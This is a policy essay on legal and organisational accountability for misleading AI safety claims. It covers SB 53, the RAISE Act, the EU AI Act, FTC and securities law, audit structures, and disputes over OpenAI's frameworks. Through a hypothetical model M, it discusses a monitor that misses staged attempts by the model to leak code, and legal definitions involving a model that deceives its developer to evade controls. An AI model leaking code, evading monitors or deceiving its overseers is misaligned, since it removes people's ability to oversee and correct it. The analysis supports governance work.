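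A better reason for restraint is that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. An engineer who expects to lose his job for leaving the monitor off has a strong reason to say nothing when he discovers the mistake, and M may then leak code for months. Fear also makes investigations harder. Haddon-Cave, for example, had no statutory powers, so he depended on people's willingness to talk to him.

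One response is to find out who did what without punishing anyone. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 went further and avoided judging individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this made its report less useful. Readers learned that "information was not shared", but not who had failed to share it, so they couldn't tell which jobs needed to change.

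He prefers the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It didn't try to assign specific blame either, but it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes and found that a regulator had missed many chances to reform a weak system. That regulator had the conflicting jobs of encouraging drilling and policing it, and the government later split it into three.

### Where just culture draws the line

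Aviation has tried to encourage candour through a just culture, in which people can report their own mistakes without fear of punishment but some conduct remains punishable. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty, but it will not do so for a deliberate breach. A 2014 European Union regulation similarly protects aviation staff whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations. Haddon-Cave recommended a just culture for military aviation in the same report that named ten people.

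Naming people is compatible with protecting them if naming is reserved for recklessness, deceit and serious neglect, and protection for honest error. The engineer who forgot to switch the monitor back on should be protected if he reports it promptly, but not an engineer who tells the executive that the monitor is running when he knows it isn't. By Haddon-Cave's account, BAE Systems' deliberate silence about the open hazards was clearly not honest error.

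It is harder to say whether QinetiQ's sign-off was reckless. Whoever signed hadn't read the reports, so he must have known he was vouching for something he hadn't checked. But recklessness usually means knowingly taking a risk, and he may not have thought he was taking one if he sincerely believed the Nimrod was safe. The more complacent an organisation is, the more easily its staff can make this defence.

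For such cases, the psychologist James Reason popularised the test of whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position. This works well for an engineer who forgets something, but badly where poor practice is normal. If nobody at a company reads safety cases before signing them, the test excuses everyone who signs. Haddon-Cave asked instead what one could reasonably expect of a person in that post. Whoever applies his test can condemn a practice that everybody follows, but also has more room to impose a standard that nobody had heard of at the time.

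Hindsight makes both tests harder to apply. Suppose two engineers leave the monitor off in the same way, and M leaks code through only one of the gaps. People will be tempted to call only the engineer who left that gap reckless. A company that wants its staff to report mistakes should judge both engineers on what they knew beforehand. Preferably, someone other than the executive who approved M should make that judgement.

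## What the law attaches to a misleading safety statement

Suppose an engineer wrongly tells the executive that M's monitor runs in every session, and the company later repeats the claim in a published report. The company may be fined for the report, but the engineer's remark probably breaks none of the laws written for AI developers, because those laws mainly govern what a company tells the public or the authorities. The remark probably doesn't break the general laws against deceiving customers and investors either.

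The AI laws are so new that no court is known to have ruled on a misleading safety statement under any of them. The first disputes have arisen under California's law.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

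A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its published safety framework.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be capable of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A false claim that M never leaks code would usually be too minor to count. But if the company had promised in its framework to monitor every session, a false claim that it was doing so could violate the second ban, even if the leak was small.

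California doesn't have to prove that the developer knew its statement was misleading, but the Act exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer must meet both conditions, so good faith alone won't protect a company that never checked the monitor's settings. A company that checked but was misled by a faulty display would have a good defence.

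The exemption is harder to apply when one team writes a statement and another knows it to be misleading. This might have happened with the sandbox claim in OpenAI's May 2026 framework. Even if the writer was sincere, a court might think it unreasonable to publish the claim without asking the people who ran the sandboxes. The Act doesn't specify whose good faith counts, or who has to prove it.

Legislators added the exemption late, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A California Legislature analysis shows that they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

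The penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the Act but owes no penalty under it, and an executive who personally wrote the lie owes none either.

The enacted text of SB 53 contains a civil penalty, although Seth and Sankarapu say the law dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, a tougher bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. As they point out, SB 53 did leave out the earlier bill's third-party safety checks. Without these, the attorney general may have to rely on the developer's own documents, or on an employee who comes forward, to learn that a statement was misleading.

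### The duty to follow a published framework

A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. It can break this rule without making any statement, for example by skipping a test it promised to run. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework has no equivalent defence in the text, though the mistake might reduce the penalty.

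A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds a commitment too burdensome is therefore safer withdrawing it openly than ignoring it.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally. The public can't obtain those summaries through a records request. The ban on misleading statements should still cover a false claim in them, because it isn't limited to public statements.

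### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that one of those safeguards was missing.

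The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no other condition. The column beside it describes the danger that a model that could bypass sandboxes and monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, might leave OpenAI unable to track other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

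OpenAI read the phrase "in conjunction with" as requiring the safeguard only for models with both capabilities. Near the end of the full system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and that it had intended this reading. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

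The table gives OpenAI some support. Its safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for the risk listed next to it. If a model lacks the autonomy that would make it dangerous, the safeguard is less necessary.

The Midas Project's reading is still the more natural one, because the condition appears in the explanation of the risk and not in the requirement. Another table in the framework says OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity row adds little to that rule. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing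 the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also limited. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards.

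Under SB 53, OpenAI can defend itself better against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of breaking its framework. Someone who read only the launch page could infer that every safeguard in the row was active, but OpenAI disclosed its narrower interpretation in the full card and could argue that it acted in good faith. That argument wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's admission about its monitoring is close to a concession that it fell short of the framework.

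The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Model Republic notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the Hugging Face attack, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

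### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May and designated as its framework under SB 53. That designation weakens any future complaint based only on the Preparedness Framework, because the Act requires a company to comply with the framework it designates. A misleading claim about the Preparedness Framework could still violate the Act's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

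The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It uses tiers to describe how dangerous a model's capabilities are. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had published no tier for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said that companies can choose their own rules but then have to follow them.

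OpenAI's wording complicates the complaint. The company commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and sets out no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but it is unclear whether those details include the tier.

But OpenAI states elsewhere in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk. This gives the Midas Project a stronger argument. If OpenAI reviewed the loss-of-control tiers for Astra, SB 53 arguably required it to publish a summary of the result. If it didn't review them, it may not have followed its framework.

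OpenAI could answer that it had already published the substance under the Preparedness Framework. This is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and the definition of Critical is almost word for word that of Tier 3, so a reader could work out the missing label. The missing label for loss of control is harder to explain, because the Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for that risk. The closest category, AI self-improvement, covers only part of it.

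The company told Fortune it was confident in its compliance. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements", but that doesn't address the missing tiers.

Even if the Midas Project is right, the penalty might be small. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. The state might argue that every missing assessment was a separate violation, but the Act has no rule for counting violations.

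### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's public enforcement has focused on the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

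The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The Act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the categories in that definition involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injured nobody doesn't clearly qualify.

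On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Two of the grounds reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), public nuisance and a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, do not depend on SB 53.

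The business-practices law suits a misleading safety claim better in some ways. The state has to show that the claim was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone intended to deceive or that a catastrophe was possible. The penalty for each violation is only a few thousand dollars, but a court may count many violations if a company repeated the claim to a large audience.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. The state will need to identify those claims and show why they misled people, because running a dangerous test does not in itself prove that OpenAI misdescribed it. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was investing significantly more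 in safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

### Who can report a false claim

SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing "covered employees" for protected reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For a report to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act.

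The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR, so an OpenAI researcher who told METR about a misleading claim would need protection from elsewhere. This is relevant to the three dismissals in October, although what the researchers told outsiders isn't public, and OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns.

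If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award her legal fees if she wins. These protections originally covered contractors too, but legislators removed that coverage, according to the California Legislature analysis. Employees who are not covered can still report a violation of the Act under a separate section of the labour code.

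Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made a report every month. Officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except for anyone the report accuses. If the safety team hid the four misses from M's first batch of trials, an evaluator could use this channel, provided she believed the danger was catastrophic or the company had broken the Act. The directors would then learn that the safety team had misled the committee, though the team would face no penalty for it under SB 53.

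### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers who make their models available in New York, whether large or not, and bans false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the Act.

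An earlier version banned developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. That ban would not have covered a company that misled people through carelessness or an honest mistake. The final version follows California's law more closely, which doesn't require knowledge, so a developer would be unwise to rely on ignorance alone as a defense.

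New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Before the act was amended, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Three separate violations could still cost a large developer up to $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California.

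The Illinois bill SB 315 provides for third-party safety audits from 2028. Shortly after OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026, CIO Dive reported that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Audits could fill one of the gaps in California's law. A state official may have only the company's published claim that M's monitor was running, but an auditor could check, if given access to the settings and logs as well as the safety case.

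### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by using a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what might undermine that judgement, and how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders contributed. This account of the decision is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a decision record, though it could still omit who objected. Most of the report stays confidential. A sample framework by METR (2025), which links to the Code, likewise treats record-keeping and public documentation as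 separate tasks.

The Code also asks a developer to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the people who manage a risk to those who oversee and check their work. OpenAI assigns its EU duties to its Irish subsidiary, so the Commission would know which company to fine but might not know which executive accepted the risk.

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, or that answers the Commission's requests for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the Act's original timetable, this power applied from August 2026.

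Suppose the Commission asked for every trial of M's monitor and the company sent only the 300 successes. The answer would be incomplete, even though each result was accurate. To fine the company, the Commission would only need to show that it had been negligent. The fine falls on the provider, not on the person who chose which trials to send. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower.

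### Deceiving customers

American developers were already subject to the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises an untested monitor as reliable could face a similar case even if the monitor works.

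For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain an order to stop but not a civil penalty, although it can seek penalties if the company later violates the order. It can also pursue individuals who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. The rule focuses on claims that affect buyers. Customers may choose Astra because of its safety claims, but nobody can buy M, so a misleading claim about M is less likely to fall under the rule.

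On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. This confirmation is not a finding that any company deceived its customers.

### Opinions in a share sale

Safety claims are often stated as opinions, such as "we believe M is safe for internal use". Investors who rely on such an opinion have some protection under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*, a 2015 US Supreme Court decision. Before selling shares to the public, the pharmacy company Omnicare had filed a registration statement in which it told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken illegal payments from drug makers.

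The court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead by omission. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The statement could mislead investors because they would reasonably assume the company had made some legal inquiry. It could also mislead them if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite.

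If the developer of M told investors that it believed its monitoring was effective, they would assume that somebody had tested the monitor and that the results broadly supported that belief. Leaving out a failed test could therefore mislead them if the failure seriously undercut that assumption. But a company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. Kagan thought that investors understand that opinions rest on conflicting facts, and that a company might not need to mention one junior lawyer's disagreement. Similarly, M's developer might not need to mention one committee member's unease about M's trials.

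The rule in *Omnicare* becomes more important as AI developers prepare to sell shares to the public. If a registration statement is materially misleading, buyers can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive or was careless. They can also sue its directors and the executives who signed the statement. In their defense, these individuals must show that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe what it said. This gives them a stronger personal incentive to check what the safety team has reported than any of the other laws discussed here.

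Before a public offering, investors who buy shares privately can sue under the general securities-fraud rule, but they have to prove intent or recklessness. Securities law protects investors' money rather than the public's safety. A false claim about biological risk might endanger many people without affecting the share price, and investors would then have little to recover.

### A false statement to an internal committee

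The table sets out who could face a penalty, and for what. It leaves out Illinois, whose contribution is audits.

| Law | What it covers | Mental state and main defence | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, statements | Misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | No knowledge needed; exempt if in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | California attorney general | Large developer |
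| SB 53, conduct | Failing to follow the published framework | None stated; no good-faith exemption | $1 million per violation | California attorney general | Large developer |
| RAISE Act | False or misleading statements, among other duties | Earlier text required knowledge; final text is closer to California's | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | New York attorney general | Large developer |
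| EU AI Act | Breach of duties; misleading answers to the Commission | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Provider |
| FTC Act | Claims likely to mislead reasonable customers | No intent needed; a reasonable basis supports the claim | Usually an order first, then penalties for violating it | FTC | Company, and individuals who took part or had control |
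| Securities Act, public offering | Misleading registration statement | None for the company; directors and signatories can show a reasonable investigation | Investors' losses | Investors | Company, directors and signatories |

The engineer's statement to the executive that the monitor was running doesn't fit easily into any row. SB 53 comes closest because its ban isn't limited to public statements, but the ban applies to statements by the developer, and an employee who misinforms a colleague isn't obviously speaking for the company. A court might decide otherwise if a senior executive misled the board, since senior executives often speak for the company.

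The disputed statements at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 would probably raise the same difficulty today, because Altman reportedly made them to a colleague and to the directors, not to the public. Delaware's fiduciary duties might apply to an officer who knowingly deceives the board, but the company or its shareholders would generally have to bring the case, and most engineers aren't officers.

A false statement made inside a company becomes a legal problem when the company repeats it to outsiders. If the executive believes the engineer and approves a report containing his claim, the company may have to show a regulator that publishing it was reasonable. If the executive signs a registration statement containing the same claim, he may have to defend himself in court. The engineer, who knew the claim was false, might be accountable only to his employer.

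## Structures that would assign responsibility

A company can hold people accountable for what they tell colleagues, even where the law doesn't, by deciding in advance whose statements it will rely on, who checks them and what happens if they are wrong. Few of the structures proposed for this need a new law.

### A name for each claim and each decision

The easiest step is to name one person as the owner of each safety claim and another as the approver of each decision. The owner vouches for the claim and withdraws it when it stops being true. The approver decides whether to act on it and must have the power to refuse. If the head of monitoring owns the claim that M's monitor runs in every session, she must find out when an engineer switches it off. Because the executive is the named approver, he can't say afterwards that he thought the committee had decided.

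OpenAI already does part of this by naming an approver in its Preparedness Framework. But a company could abuse the arrangement by naming somebody junior, who then takes the blame for decisions other people made. British financial regulation addresses this risk by having the regulator vet nominees beforehand.

### Britain's senior managers regime

In 2013 a parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed. It applied to banks from March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime.

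Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business he or she answers for. The firm submits this statement when it asks the regulator to approve the manager, and submits a new one when the responsibilities change significantly. Banks also keep a map of how the statements fit together, which makes it easier to spot a responsibility that nobody holds. The certification half of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious harm. The firm must certify every year that these people are fit for their jobs, but this certification doesn't cover any particular document.

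If a firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager was responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager. It has to show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped that rule before it took effect.

Two cases are similar to the problem with M. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which promptly failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the system. The PRA decided he hadn't done enough to check it, and fined him £81,620 in 2023. In 2019 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter to the FCA that gave a misleading account of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Others had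 drafted the letter, but a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on Staley in June 2025 and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

In the regime's first seven years, the regulators seem to have fined only two bank executives for breaking its conduct rules: Abarca, and Staley for an earlier attempt to unmask a whistleblower. So few fines could mean that the regime deters misconduct, or that cases are too hard to prove. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, around 95% of the firms it surveyed thought it had improved behaviour, though firms have some reason to please their regulator. Many also found it burdensome, and in July 2025 the government proposed to simplify it.

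An AI company could adopt the statements of responsibilities immediately, but it would still lack a regulator that can reject a figurehead and penalise a manager the company would prefer to protect.

### Signing for accuracy

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement. They also accept responsibility for internal controls that bring important information to their attention, and certify that they have evaluated whether those controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud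 by people with a significant role in them.

Section 906 adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

The words "to their knowledge" would protect an executive who honestly believed the engineer. The duty to maintain controls removes much of that protection, because the executive would also have to vouch for a process for informing him when the monitor is off. Many companies also have subordinates sign internal certifications. In M's case, the engineer would sign for the settings and the safety team for the completeness of the trials. The engineer's lie to a colleague would then be a signed false statement, but a company with a just culture could still protect him if he had made an honest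 mistake.

Prosecutors have seldom used section 906. The best-known attempt followed a huge accounting fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005. He denied knowing about the fraud, and signing a certification doesn't prove that the signer knew it was false.

Studies of the wider effects have found mixed results. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often distorted real business decisions, such as by cutting useful spending, to reach the same profit figure. The study can't separate the effects of certification from those of the rest of the Act. Hirtle (2006) found that investors rewarded banks that certified their accounts in the summer of 2002, when regulators first ordered large companies to do so. Bhattacharya,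 Groznik and Haslem (2007) looked at companies more broadly and found no detectable effect on the market.

Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, but nobody has equivalent standards for judging whether a model is safe, so an executive who certified that M was "safe" would be giving an opinion. It would be more useful for the executive to certify facts, such as that the safety team reported every trial and that the monitor covered every session in the past quarter. An investigator could then use the records to show if any of those statements were false.

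### Stating what the signer understands

A person can sign truthfully without understanding the safety argument. To prevent this, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposed in August 2026 a written claim of understanding called a Personal Understanding Statement. In it, a decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. If the last claim fails, the statement fails even if the other three hold, because the decision-maker may thoroughly understand the wrong question.

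For each part, the decision-maker declares either direct grasp or "warranted deference". Direct grasp means they can reconstruct and defend that part unaided. Warranted deference means they know its role in the case and can give reasons to trust the people who understand it. They also list what they don't grasp and whether the decision depends on it. M's executive may have no idea how the monitor classifies network traffic, which is tolerable if he has good reason to trust its measured miss rate. But if he doesn't know whether the staged attempts resemble real ones, he has to find out, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

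The proposal reports two exercises that tried out its method. In the first, four people spent 12 weeks playing roles at the fictional company RobotCorp, which wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They started from Google DeepMind's published safety case, but it covered Google's internal use and a far higher level of harm than RobotCorp could tolerate. They eventually replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision about whether to invest in better controls. Writing the statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves.

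As a second test, the team sketched how the method might apply to the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the evidence is much less direct and the stakes are extreme. They concluded that the method could still expose weakly justified steps.

The tests for decision-makers include defending the case without an AI assistant and finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. No one has tried these tests yet. The evidence so far is that a small team could produce the documents and judged the work useful.

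In a large company, deference could defeat the purpose of the statements. A chief executive might defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers, and the paper does not specify how each of them should justify doing so. The statements would still show an investigator where to look, since each person's statement would give a reason for trusting the next person.

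### A reviewer whose career doesn't depend on the launch

Reviewers who understand a safety case may still judge it leniently if the head of the product decides their pay and promotion. A developer could address this by having someone outside the product line make those decisions, and preferably by requiring the board's agreement before anyone can dismiss a senior reviewer. This would mainly help catch unsupported claims, which reviewers can recognise but may hesitate to challenge. OpenAI's advisory group lacks this independence because the leadership it advises appoints its members.

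Banking offers some evidence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) rated the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks, partly by how senior and well paid the chief risk officer was. Banks with higher ratings before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. But cautious banks may choose strong risk officers, so the study doesn't prove that the officers caused the difference.

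Nearly everyone at an AI developer may own shares, including reviewers in a separate department, so a successful launch would make them richer. The company can't remove this financial interest entirely without making the reviewers' job unattractive. But it can pay them more in salary and less in shares, and make them wait years to sell, so that they would also lose money if a disaster followed the launch.

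### Letting the board see the originals

Directors usually read summaries that managers have prepared. With direct access to the original records, they could find the early batch in the evaluator's report on M in which the monitor missed four attempts, and compare it with the one-page summary. They could also look up an approval that a chief executive had reported to them. Helen Toner's request for OpenAI's safety approvals shows the value of checking, though that check depended on her thinking to ask.

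Directors are part-time and few of them can judge a machine-learning experiment, so giving them access to everything may not help. But they can find gaps in approval records by checking a random sample. If one approval in ten lacks a proper record and a director checks five at random each quarter, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, in the first quarter and 88% over a year of 20 checks. To do this, she needs only a complete list of launches and the authority to open the files.

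### Internal audit

A board can also employ full-time internal auditors to check whether the company's risk management works as managers describe it. Jonas Schuett proposed this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. Schuett argued that they could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

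For M, an auditor would count the sessions in which the monitor was running. She could also compare the list of models in use with the list of approvals, which is the most direct way to find unrecorded exemptions.

The WorldCom fraud shows both the value of internal audit and its weak point. In 2002 the company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that it had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The finance chief, to whom Cooper partly reported, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. If Cooper had had no route to the board, the finance chief might have stopped her.

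Schuett acknowledged that senior management can capture an internal audit team, that audits add friction, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. To guard against capture, the board can appoint the head of audit and set the budget. It is harder to ensure that auditors have the ability they need. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including how much technical information auditors see, whether to hire them or contract them in, and how often they should audit without slowing everyone down. No AI developer has published results showing whether any of this works.

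### External audit

Outsiders can report things that employees would suffer for reporting. They may also question assumptions that everyone in the company shares. But an external auditor that the company chooses and pays has a motive to please it, and WorldCom's external auditor missed the accounting fraud there.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some plants instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. Measuring pollution is much simpler than judging whether a model is safe, but auditors chosen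 and paid by AI developers have the same incentive to report favorable results.

AI developers choose their own evaluators. Experts see this as a threat to independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. An industry fund that assigned and paid auditors would help, as would requiring a company to explain publicly why it dismissed one. But there are few qualified auditors to assign.

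Developers object that an auditor who sees everything could leak trade secrets or help an attacker. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. But a company can limit what an auditor publishes without limiting what the auditor sees. An auditor could see all the evidence about M's monitor, give the board an unredacted report and publish a shorter one that identifies what the company removed.

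### The White House accord

In September 2026 six American companies promised to adopt several of these structures together. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to four things:

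- Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

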